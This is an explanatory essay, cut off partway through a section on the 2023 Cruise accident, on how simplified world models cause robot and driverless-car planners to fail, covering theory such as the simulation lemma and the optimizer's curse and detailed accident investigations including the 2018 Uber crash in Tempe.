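# Robot planners that failed because their world models were simplified, and what they show about foundation-model agents

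## How a planner uses a world model, and what gets left out

A robot planner is the part of a robot's software that compares possible actions by their predicted results and picks one. The predictions come from a world model, which is whatever the system uses to represent its current surroundings and predict what will happen next. Driverless cars, delivery drones and many warehouse robots choose their movements this way. Every world model simplifies the world by leaving things out or replacing them with cruder assumptions. Most of these simplifications do no harm, but some may matter a great deal. For example, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the driverless test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, never accurately predicted her path.

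Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) finds it applied to equations of motion, video generators and learned simulators, and adds that even a policy (a rule that turns a system's observations into actions) can contain a model implicitly. The broad sense is useful for studying failures because an omission in any of these forms can cause one.

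### The planning cycle

Suppose a household robot has to carry a full mug of coffee from the kitchen to someone at a desk, and a dog is lying on the rug in between.

The robot's camera first gives it a partial view of the room, which shows the dog's back but not whether the dog is asleep. The robot then estimates the state of the room. In the standard method, which Zhu sets out, the software uses its previous estimate and the robot's last action to predict where everything should be now, then corrects that prediction with the new camera image. The result is a set of probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the dog is asleep. The world model then predicts, step by step, what each candidate plan would lead to, and the planner scores each predicted outcome.

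Suppose the score is one point per second of travel plus 100 points for a spill, and the lowest total wins. Crossing the rug takes 8 seconds and, with the dog there, carries a 10% chance of a spill, so it scores 8 + 10 = 18. Going round the table takes 12 seconds with a 1% chance of a spill, which scores 12 + 1 = 13, so the robot goes round the table. If the model leaves out the dog, the predicted chance of a spill on the rug falls to 1% and the rug scores 9. The robot's arithmetic is still correct, but it now crosses the rug and walks into the dog.

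An omission of this kind biases the planner's choices as well as adding random error. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a planner searching through many sampled plans can exploit the errors in its model, because it favours actions whose results the model overrates. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) makes the same point about repeated search against one imperfect predictor. In the earlier example, the planner chose the rug because its model left out the dog. The more routes a planner compares, the more likely it is to find one that looks good only because of something the model lacks.

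In the last part of the cycle, the robot carries out only the first step of the chosen plan, looks again and replans. Engineers call this closed-loop planning, and it can often make up for a surprisingly poor model. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) executed the action sequences that planners had considered using two published world models, and compared the planners' scores with the outcomes. On a maze task the planner succeeded in 91% of episodes, yet the top-scored plan at the end of a search was no more likely to succeed than one picked at random. A wider search and fresh observations helped to make up the difference. Replanning works in a maze, where a wrong turn wastes a few seconds, but it works less well when the robot is handling a mug of coffee, because it can't undo a spill.

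### Why every model is a simplification

As *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out, each candidate plan requires a run of the model, so the time available for a decision limits how many plans a robot can compare. If the mug robot must decide every tenth of a second and one run takes 2 milliseconds, it can compare 50 plans. With a more detailed model that takes 10 milliseconds per run, it can compare only 10. A more detailed model can therefore lead to worse behaviour, because the robot compares fewer plans and, if replanning is too slow, acts on outdated information about the room.

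Data also limits how complete a world model can be. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, argue that no amount of design effort or training data yields a perfect description of an open environment. Designers cannot list every condition an action depends on or every indirect effect, and products end up in places where nobody tested them. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem that emerged only after the product reached Asia.

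A world model may also leave out what people and animals intend and how they will react. Sensors can't measure intentions, so a pedestrian standing at the kerb looks the same to a camera whether they are about to cross or waiting for a friend. Reactions are just as hard to supply to the model. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe driverless cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road because the software had no information that birds move when a car edges forward. Engineers later added that information.

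All models leave things out. A weather model, for example, doesn't need to include the colour of the roofs. *On some Foundational Aspects of Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes models as dropping details that are irrelevant "(or believed to be irrelevant)". The failures come from details that were wrongly believed to be irrelevant.

### Six kinds of simplification

The examples in this table are invented.

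| Simplification | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing possibility: the model has no entry for something that can happen | A lawn robot's list of obstacles has trees and fences but no hedgehogs. |
| Discarded history: the model drops what happened a moment ago | A trolley robot treats a child who ran behind a sofa as gone. |
| Wrong shape or body: the model gets the size or form of something wrong, including the robot itself | A robot plans a path for its base and hits the door frame with the tray it is carrying. |
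| Single-signal state: the model infers a whole situation from one reading | A lift robot takes "door sensor clear" to mean that everyone has got out. |
| Out-of-date map: the model describes the world as it used to be | A delivery robot heads for a ramp that builders removed last week. |
| Misweighted consequence: the model predicts an outcome but gives it the wrong importance | A cleaning robot treats a scratched table and a scratched child as equal costs. |

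Some real cases fit more than one row of the table. When the vacuum cleaner mistook the woman's hair for dust, its model may have left out the possibility that people lie on floors, or it may have inferred the state of the floor from too little information.

A misweighted consequence can be seen as a fault in either the model or the goal. In the mug example, if the dog is back in the model but the penalty for a spill is cut from 100 points to 20, the rug scores 8 + 2 = 10 and the table 12.2, so the robot crosses the rug even though it predicted the risk correctly. One engineer will say the model lacks the fact that coffee destroys laptops, and another will say the robot was given the wrong goal. Saisubramanian and colleagues discuss a driverless car that splashes pedestrians because driving fast through puddles saves time. They blame the limited scope of the car's model and consider its goal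 of a short journey legitimate. That is reasonable for puddles, but the same reasoning, taken far enough, would make every bad goal a gap in the model. Cases of this kind are therefore weaker evidence about world models than the other five kinds.

### The test for counting a case

A failure counts as a case of model simplification if the same planner would have acted correctly with a fuller model. The robot that walked into the dog is one such case, because it would have gone round the table if its model had included the dog and nothing else had changed.

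Other faults can cause the same spill but fail the test. If grease on the lens hides the dog, the fault is in the sensor, and a detailed model of dogs won't help. If the owner told the robot only to minimise time, the goal is wrong, and the robot will predict the spill and accept it. If a programmer reversed the ranking so that the robot chooses the worst plan, better predictions won't prevent the spill. Poor supervision, such as leaving the room instead of watching the robot, usually adds to one of the other faults rather than replacing it.

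A "fuller" world model needs a limit, because otherwise any accident could be called a modelling failure in hindsight. The added fact should be one that the robot's working sensors could have supplied or its engineers could have stored in advance, and the planner must still be able to decide in time.

Safety engineers have made similar distinctions for years. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) describes any controller, human or software, as acting on a "process model" of the thing it controls. Accidents can happen when that model differs from the real state, but also because of a wrong decision rule, faulty sensors or actuators, or bad management, and Leveson finds that many of these usually combine. They did in the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. Everyone involved believed that a chemical used to warm up the reactor could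 not react with the catalyst. Scientists had once shown this to be true, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests, so the process model was out of date. The reactor also had too few temperature sensors to detect hot spots, the automatic control system gave almost no help during start-up, and the operators had no training in starting the plant. A correct belief about the catalyst might well have prevented the explosion, but so might an automatic emergency stop, which is why a simplification that passes the test is one cause of an accident but seldom the only one.

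### Explicit and implicit world models

In a conventional driverless car, engineers write much of the world model by hand, including the list of object types, the equations for braking and the map. Other engineers train a neural network to predict what will happen. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) lists written equations, neural predictors and video generators as forms of world model. All three are explicit, meaning that a separate component takes a situation and a proposed action and returns a prediction, which an engineer can compare with what happened.

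Foundation-model agents, systems in which a large pretrained model chooses actions in software or through a robot body, often have no world-model component. A vision-language-action model takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. According to Zhu, many of these models learn by imitating demonstrations, without explicitly predicting what a movement will do. Researchers have also tried general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude as robot controllers. Language models learn to predict the next word in text that is full of actions and their consequences, so they may absorb a good deal about how the world works. But Zhu cautions that this training does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar actions or over long stretches of time.

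Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, an agent must contain a world model. Their proof extracts the model from the agent's choices between goals. For example, an experimenter could ask a robot pushing a sticking door to commit, with its first action, to one of two goals: that the door opens at most six times in ten pushes, or that it opens more than six times. The experimenter then repeats the question with seven, and so on. A competent agent commits to the likelier goal, so the number at which its choice switches indicates how often the door opens. Repeating this for every situation and action produces a predictive model, with an error that shrinks as the agent masters longer goals.

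According to the proof, an agent that is good only at goals one step away need not contain a world model. An agent that is imperfect, or limited to goals of finite length, need not have learned low-probability events, and many accidents start with such events. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that see only part of their world and act partly at random, though the model that can be recovered from a randomised agent is less accurate.

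With an explicit model, engineers can test whether a missing entry caused the failure by adding it and running the scene again. A network's weights have no such entry to add, so an experimenter can instead state the missing fact in the agent's instructions and see whether its action changes. If the agent already answers correctly when asked about the fact but still acts wrongly, it had the information and the failure lies in how it used it. Conventional robots offer few precedents for this kind of failure.

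### What each kind of evidence can show

Richens and colleagues assume, among other things, that every state of the world can be reached from every other, so their proof does not cover a home where a broken mug stays broken.

Accident investigations give the best account of single events. The NTSB's stated job is to find probable causes, and under its rules investigations are fact-finding and do not assign fault or blame. Its reports can trace the causes of a crash to the software, the operator and the company. They cannot be used to estimate how common a failure is, because investigators study only a handful of crashes, mostly serious ones.

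Company statements are useful mainly for what companies admit in them. Companies choose what to disclose, so leaving out a cause is no evidence that the cause was absent.

A recall filing is the report that a manufacturer must send to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, about a safety defect, including one in software. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2015) normally requires it within five working days of the manufacturer determining that the defect affects safety. The filing must describe the defect, the events that led to that determination, and the remedy. These legal duties make it better evidence than a press release, but it is still the manufacturer's own diagnosis, and describing a remedy does not prove that the remedy worked.

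Before-and-after records can help with that last question if they are good enough, but routes, weather and fleet size all change while engineers install a repair. NHTSA warns that the number of US crash reports for automated vehicles is not a meaningful measure of safety, because several companies may report the same crash and none has to say how many vehicles it runs. In 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) was still asking the regulator to require standardised reports of miles driven.

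Controlled experiments come closest to running the test directly, because an experimenter can change one fact and hold the rest fixed, but many don't go that far. *Physical AI* notes that one robot planner's published results measure the whole system, without separating the quality of its intermediate goals from the skill of the controller that carries them out. Zhang and Li's maze shows how much a success rate can leave out. A laboratory task may also be tidier than a street or a company's computer network.

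Incident reports are the weakest evidence of why deployed AI agents fail. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, relies largely on media reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from the database, and found that an effort to add official responses from developers had produced very few. Such records can establish that a kind of failure happens outside the laboratory, but they seldom contain the logs needed to identify what the agent's world model left out.

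## What theory says about planning with a simplified model

Mathematics can show how much harm a slightly wrong world model could do, when a crude model does no harm, and whether an agent can manage without a world model, although it can't explain a particular crash. Most of the results come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns to choose actions that earn high rewards.

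### How far a small error can spread

Suppose a robot earns between 0 and 1 point at every step. A point earned now counts in full, a point one step from now counts for g, a point two steps from now for g², and so on, where g is a little below 1. A plan is a complete rule for what to do in each situation, so a robot following one can look again after every step. The value of a plan is the total of these discounted points. A robot that earns a full point at every step forever gets 1/(1−g), which is 100 when g = 0.99.

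The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits the error in a model's estimate of such a plan's value. Assume the model's rewards are correct but some of its probabilities are wrong. Total variation distance measures how much probability the model puts on the wrong outcomes. If a door sticks 3% of the time and the model puts the chance at 2%, the distance is 0.01. Let e be the largest such distance in any situation. The argument has five steps.

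1. The value of a situation is the reward now plus g times the average value of what comes next. This holds both in the world and in the model.
2. The two values can therefore differ for two reasons: the model averages over the wrong next situations, or it misjudges what those situations are worth.
3. Every situation is worth between 0 and 1/(1−g), so misplacing a share e of the probability shifts the average by at most e/(1−g). Discounted by one step, that is g·e/(1−g).
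4. Call the largest misjudgement in any situation D. Misjudging the next situations then adds at most g·D.
5. So D is at most g·e/(1−g) + g·D, which rearranges to D ≤ g·e/(1−g)².

With g = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the limit is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99 points out of a possible 100. The lemma therefore doesn't rule out an error of almost the full range, even when the model misplaces only 1% of the probability at each step.

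The bound is an upper limit of 99 points, not a prediction, and it rules out very little. Part of the looseness comes from the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024) point out in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that the proof lets the model misplace another 1% of probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 100%. By tracking only the probability that has not yet been misplaced, they lower the limit to about 49.7 points, and they prove that no lower limit holds in general.

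A simple case reaches that limit. A robot earns 1 point per step while it runs, but at each step it has a 1% chance of getting permanently stuck under a shelf. A model that omits this risk predicts a single step correctly 99% of the time, but it gives the plan a value of 100 when the true value is about 50.3.

The same model can come with a useful guarantee for short plans and a useless one for long plans. With g = 0.9, the best possible total is 10, and the original lemma limits the error to 0.9, or 9% of the maximum. Lobel and Parr also show that a planner that picks the best plan according to its model loses at most twice the bound, because the model may underestimate the best plan and overestimate the chosen one. For g = 0.99, twice the bound of 49.7 is 99.4, out of a possible 100.

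The lemma also includes errors in places where the robot never goes. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version that averages the error only over the situations the plan reaches in the model, but its constant is twice as large.

### Why planners find their models' errors

The lemma bounds the error in one plan's score. But a planner compares many plans and, as with the route across the rug, tends to pick one that its model scores too high. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that we should expect the chosen option to turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is right on average.

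Suppose 100 plans have the same true value, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the plan with the highest estimate will appear about 2.5 better than it is. With 10 plans, the average overestimate is about 1.5.

If all the plans are equally good, the robot's forecast is inaccurate but it does no worse by its choice. It can do worse when the model estimates the value of some plans more accurately than others. An example is a choice between a safe plan worth exactly 1, which the model values correctly, and uncertain plans that are all worth 0.

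| Uncertain plans compared | Average overestimate of the best-looking one | Chance that it looks better than the safe plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 40% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 100 | 2.5 | over 99.9% |

In this example, a planner that compares more plans chooses a worse one. The effect is weaker when the plans differ widely in true value, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to their simulation results. Real errors are also seldom independent. If the model leaves out the dog on the rug, the planner overrates every route across the rug. Comparing more of those routes changes little, but the planner wrongly compares the rug with the way round the table every time.

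Reinforcement learning researchers call this model exploitation. More computation doesn't fix it. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that a model's prediction adds no evidence beyond the model's input, so a planner can't make a better decision than its information supports, however many futures it simulates.

Smith and Winkler's remedy was hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post looking back at their paper, finds the same method in a similar article from a year later. The method pulls each estimate towards what is typical for plans of that kind, and pulls unreliable estimates harder. In the table, the estimates for the uncertain plans would fall back to 0, and the planner would choose the safe one. But the method requires knowing how unreliable each estimate is, and nothing in a model that leaves out the dog shows that its scores for the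 rug are poor.

In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to tell real events from predicted ones, in order to learn where the model is unreliable. They also trained the robot's policy to avoid situations where the predictions looked unrealistic. Their method performed about as well as earlier ones overall, and better on some tasks that require a lot of exploration.

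### Accurate models that plan badly

Since Lobel and Parr's bound can't be improved, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from changing the model's training objective. In model-based reinforcement learning, a system learns a world model from data and uses it to choose actions. Training usually favours accurate predictions, but the planner needs a correct ranking of actions. Lambert and colleagues called this objective mismatch in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They examined its effects in simulated control tasks and argue that a better fit to the data does not necessarily mean better control.

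The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a model with limited capacity that learns to predict camera images. The model may concentrate on the background, because this reduces the average error more than tracking a small moving object does. In an image of 10,000 pixels, a model that draws the walls perfectly but omits a 20-pixel ball still gets 99.8% of the pixels right. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reports that a model's predictive accuracy often doesn't correlate with the quality of the actions chosen using it.

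According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), the mismatch is often acceptable for a single task, because the model only has to fit the situations the robot meets in that task. The mismatch becomes critical when the environment changes. A model's high accuracy on familiar streets is therefore weak evidence of how a car will plan on unfamiliar ones.

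### When a coarse model is good enough

A planner does not necessarily need a detailed model. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm et al., 2020) argues that an agent with limited capacity should use it to model whatever affects the value of its plans. Two models are value equivalent, for given sets of plans and value functions, if they produce the same Bellman updates. A Bellman update is the sum in step 1 of the lemma, which is the reward now plus g times the average value of what comes next.

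Suppose a lift takes either 8 or 12 seconds to arrive, with equal probability, but a robot's model predicts exactly 10. If the robot loses a point for each second, the model gets the average loss right and ranks the lift correctly against the ramp. But the predicted arrival time is always wrong, so the model's total variation error is 1, the largest possible. The simulation lemma therefore offers no guarantee for this model, even though it is adequate for the choice the robot has to make.

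If the robot now has to get a parcel to a van that leaves in 11 seconds, the model predicts certain success, but the robot misses the van half the time. Value equivalence holds only for the specified plans and goals. As the sets of plans and value functions grow, fewer models are value-equivalent. If the sets include every possible plan and value function, only a model with the true rewards and probabilities is.

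Grimm and colleagues argue that the principle underlies several successful systems, including MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go with a learned model. The follow-up *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) criticises the classical way of learning models because it ignores what the model is for and so may spend effort on irrelevant aspects of the world.

A simplification therefore does harm only when it changes which plan the planner ranks highest. A harmless simplification can become harmful when the robot gets a new task or when its planner considers plans its engineers didn't anticipate.

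### Whether agents without an explicit model have one anyway

The results so far concern planners with a separate world model. Many foundation-model agents lack one, so it matters whether a capable agent must contain a model in some other form.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) describe the world as a network of causes. An agent makes one decision, which does not affect those causes, and the best decision depends on the state of the world. The agent is told about any change to the world before it decides. They assume that it still decides well after a change to any single cause, and after any random mixture of such changes. They prove that, in almost all such worlds, an optimal agent's decisions reveal every direct or indirect cause of what it is trying to achieve, along with the probabilities.

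The proof uses the point at which a decision switches. Suppose a robot can take a path or a detour. It loses 1 point for taking the detour and 5 for meeting a puddle on the path, and puddles form only after rain. An experimenter tells the robot that it will rain with probability q, and raises q until the robot switches to the detour. If it switches at q = 0.4, the expected losses are equal there, so 5 × 0.4 × p = 1, where p is the chance that rain leaves a puddle. This gives p = 0.5. The experimenter can work back through the network in this way, one link at a time.

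If an agent is slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered network grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the network may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find good decisions after such changes. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. To judge risks well there without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms.

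These are strong assumptions. A car's decisions do affect what happens next, although Richens and Everitt expect the proof could be extended to such cases. A LessWrong post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that real agents have to detect changes through their own sensors. One of the paper's authors replied that this is strictly harder than adapting to a known change, so an agent that manages it must have learned the causal model too. The reply is correct, but few real agents are likely to meet the harder condition. The post also objects to the term "world model". The theorem concerns behaviour, and reconstructing a network from an agent's decisions does not show that the agent uses anything like it.

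The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues, which recovers a model from an agent's choices between goals, does cover agents whose actions change the world. It assumes a finite world with fixed rules, which the agent sees completely, and an agent that does not act at random. For every goal with up to n successive parts, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1−d times that of the best possible agent. If an action leads to some outcome with probability P, the recovered model is then wrong about P by at most

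√( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−d)) ).

For a very capable agent, with n = 101 and d = 0.1, the possible error is about 0.07 for an outcome with a probability of 0.5 and about 0.015 for one with a probability of 0.01. The second error is larger than the probability itself, so the agent's model could leave the event out altogether and still satisfy the theorem. Reducing that error to 0.001 would take goals with about 22,000 parts. In the shelf example, leaving out a 1% event halved the value of the plan. The theorem doesn't cover that example, because the robot getting stuck for good is irreversible, like the mug breaking.

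Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models from agents in a small, randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, even when the agents failed completely at some goals. But they caution that their proof shows a model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent plans with it. A foundation-model agent that handles many long tasks well can probably make usable predictions about common events, but not necessarily about rare ones.

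An agent with a single job may contain much less information about its world than a full model of it would. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that the best policy for one reward contains n log m bits of information about a world with n states and m actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full description of the world takes 2,000 transition probabilities.

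### Later extensions

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) brings the argument closer to foundation models. It proves that an agent that can carry out basic language instructions, such as picking up a block, across many tasks must have a partial world model covering those actions. The proof doesn't guarantee that the model covers any other actions.

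Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, dispute the assumption that one failure rate can hold for all goals. They prove that any imperfect agent that reacts only to its current situation will exceed any such limit on some sufficiently long goal. They instead certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. In a key-and-door task with goals 100 parts deep, this cut the guaranteed error bound from 5.31% to 0.67%. In a maze with 625 states, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both lay on certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops when its targets lay on uncertified ones. The method needs the true transition probabilities from a simulator or logs for comparison, so it suits a test site better than an open street. Where certification fails, Lu and colleagues can't tell whether the agent's model or its planning is at fault.

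The extension to agents that see only part of their world has a limitation that matters for robots. Cifuentes defines the goals by the true state of the world, so an agent can reach a goal without detecting that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if taking longer counts against the agent, as it does for any delivery robot.

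*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that an agent performs well on average, and allows for randomness and for an agent that sees only part of its environment. Under those conditions, the agent must have a memory that distinguishes situations with different likely futures, but only where its tasks test the difference. A car whose tasks never involved a hidden pedestrian need not remember whether a child has just run into the gap between two parked vans.

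Nayebi also proves a limit on what anyone can learn from a recovered model. Even a perfect model gives only the probability of a collision if a car brakes and the probability if it doesn't. To determine whether a particular collision would have happened if the car had braked, an accident investigator generally also needs evidence from the crash itself, because the answer depends on how chance events in the two cases are linked.

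## Accident investigations of driverless cars

To judge whether a better prediction would have prevented a crash, investigators need to know what the car's software predicted. Driverless cars log what their sensors detected, how the software classified it and where the software expected it to go. Two serious accidents have detailed public reconstructions based on such logs. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, and a driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco in 2023. Two earlier collisions happened at lower speeds.

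### Collisions in 2007 and 2016

In 2007 the US defence research agency DARPA held the Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars on a closed course of ordinary-looking streets. Midway through, MIT's Land Rover and Cornell's Chevrolet Tahoe collided at low speed. In *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened*, a joint study by the two teams, Fletcher, Teller and colleagues traced the collision to the design of both cars. The cars had trouble detecting slow-moving vehicles, each failed to anticipate what the other would do, and their planners gave too much weight to staying in lane relative to keeping clear of other vehicles. The first two problems are gaps in what the software represented, so the collision was partly due to simplified world models. The third concerns how the planners scored their options, and better predictions might not have overcome it.

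The second collision, in February 2016, is a clearer case. A Google test car in California was edging back towards the centre of its lane, near some sandbags, when it touched the side of a bus. The car was doing less than 2 mph and the bus about 15 mph, according to the accident report quoted in the BBC's *Google self-driving car hits a bus*. Google said, in a statement quoted in Dezeen's *Google's self-driving vehicle crashes with bus in California*, that the software had detected the bus but predicted that it would yield because the car was ahead of it. If the software had predicted that the bus would keep going, the same planner would presumably have waited. Google's engineers could also have stored the missing fact in advance. They added it after the collision by making the software less ready to assume that buses and other large vehicles will yield.

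The car wrongly predicted that the bus would slow or stop, an easy mistake that its human test driver also made, according to Government Technology's *For the first time Google admits partial blame for self-driving car crash*. Until a few weeks earlier, Google's cars had always kept to the middle of the lane. Engineers then programmed them to move aside at traffic lights to avoid annoying the drivers behind. A car that stays in the middle of its lane seldom has to merge in front of a bus, so the crude assumption about buses probably did little harm until engineers added a manoeuvre that relied on it. The evidence for all of this comes from Google, though it had little to gain by inventing a fault in its own software.

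### Tempe, second by second

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Uber's experimental automated driving system was driving a Volvo SUV north in the right-hand lane of Mill Avenue in Tempe. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the median strip on the left, at a place with no crosswalk.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how the software predicted where objects would go. It labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", and the label determined the object's likely goal. The software normally assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would follow the lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as standing still. Pedestrians had a goal only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, the software could predict a pedestrian's path from their measured speed,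 but only while it kept labelling them as a pedestrian.

The software combined the goal with the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history. But whenever the object's label changed, the software discarded this history and treated the object as new. This table, drawn from the log, shows the results.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
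| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and in its path |

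The software never labelled her a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross the road, although she was crossing it the whole time. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner planned a path round her on the right, which would have worked if she had been standing still, but she was walking to the right.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an imminent collision, and a rule called action suppression took effect. For one second the system held off braking while it checked that the danger was real and gave the operator a chance to take over, but it did not alert her. After that, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed if this could still prevent a crash, but it would not brake that hard merely to make a crash less severe. Braking within those limits could no longer prevent the crash, so the system sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned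 the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

### What the pedestrian's motion would have predicted

The NTSB's measurements can be used to estimate where she was heading. She was about 10 feet from the median kerb 5.6 seconds before impact, and had just entered the left through lane at 3.9 seconds. The road is 51 feet wide, and its right-hand side consists of two 13.6-foot through lanes and a 4-foot bicycle lane, so the left through lane begins 51 − 4 − (2 × 13.6) = 19.8 feet from the median. She had therefore walked about 9.8 feet in 1.7 seconds, or 5.8 feet per second.

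At that pace she would reach the car's lane, 33.4 feet from the median, 1.5 seconds before impact, which is when the log first records her partly in the lane. At impact she would be about 42 feet from the median, 2 feet to the right of the middle of the lane. The damage to the front of the car was also slightly right of centre. If the estimate of how far she had walked is off by a foot either way, she would still be in the car's lane when the car arrived.

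At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet away and travelling at 44.8 mph, or 65.7 feet per second. Police found in tests that it could brake at 0.92 g, about 29.6 feet per second squared. Its minimum stopping distance was therefore 65.7² / (2 × 29.6), or about 73 feet.

Uber's system had gentler braking limits. It could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), but braking could increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to build up. Under those limits the car needed about 138 feet to stop. That left 105 feet to spare, so it could have waited another 1.6 seconds before braking. The car therefore had time to slow down gently and see whether she would stop at the edge of the traffic lane. This would have avoided the unpleasant ride that comes from braking hard for everyone who might step out.

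The case passes the test because the car's sensors had already measured the missing information, and extending a straight line takes a computer almost no time. Keeping the tracking history might not have been enough on its own, though. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the label had stayed the same for 0.3 seconds, so the software used the pedestrian's recent positions, but it still predicted that she would follow the lane as a vehicle would. The model probably needed both to keep a lasting record of her movement and to allow for the possibility that a person might cross there.

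Uber added both after the crash. It then ran the crash data through its September 2018 software, which correctly labelled her a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This supports the diagnosis but doesn't prove it, because the new software also contained other changes and Uber ran the simulation itself.

Uber's software made no provision for people who cross between junctions, although the company had good reason to know about them. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for them.

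### The braking rules, the operator and the company

The Tempe crash also involved a fault outside the world model. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had predicted the collision, but its rules for acting on a prediction kept the car from braking hard. Uber had introduced one of these rules, called action suppression, because its experimental system was prone to false alarms that could make the car brake violently for no reason. This safeguard against false alarms depended on an alert operator.

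The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the rules affected the impact speed. The car was about 73 feet from the pedestrian when action suppression began. If it had started braking at once, within the limits then in force, it would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. The reduction would have been small because the braking built up so slowly. After the crash, Uber abolished action suppression, allowed the car to brake to reduce the severity of a crash, and let the braking build up four times as fast. With those changes, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

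The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking might have saved the pedestrian. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her movement, and its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It began braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. Slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the true success rate might be lower, but it suggests that the car could have avoided killing her even if it predicted the collision late. Uber had switched Volvo's system off whenever its own was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes weren't designed to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Uber's and Volvo's engineers solved both problems after the crash.

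The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up again 1 second before it. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond.

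The investigators also blamed Uber's safety culture. The division that ran the tests had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two operators to one. It filmed the operators but seldom checked the recordings. The investigators noted that people are very poor at supervising automation that rarely fails, so Uber should have expected some operators to stop watching. Outside Uber, Arizona's weak oversight of testing contributed to the crash, as did the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

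The operator's distraction explains why nobody corrected the software's mistake, but not why the software made it. Either an attentive operator or software that kept track of the pedestrian's movement would probably have saved her life. The Tempe crash is therefore good evidence that a simplified world model can contribute to a death, but it can't show that the model mattered more than the operator or the company.

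### San Francisco: the first impact

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had nobody on board. It hit her and stopped, then drove on with her underneath.

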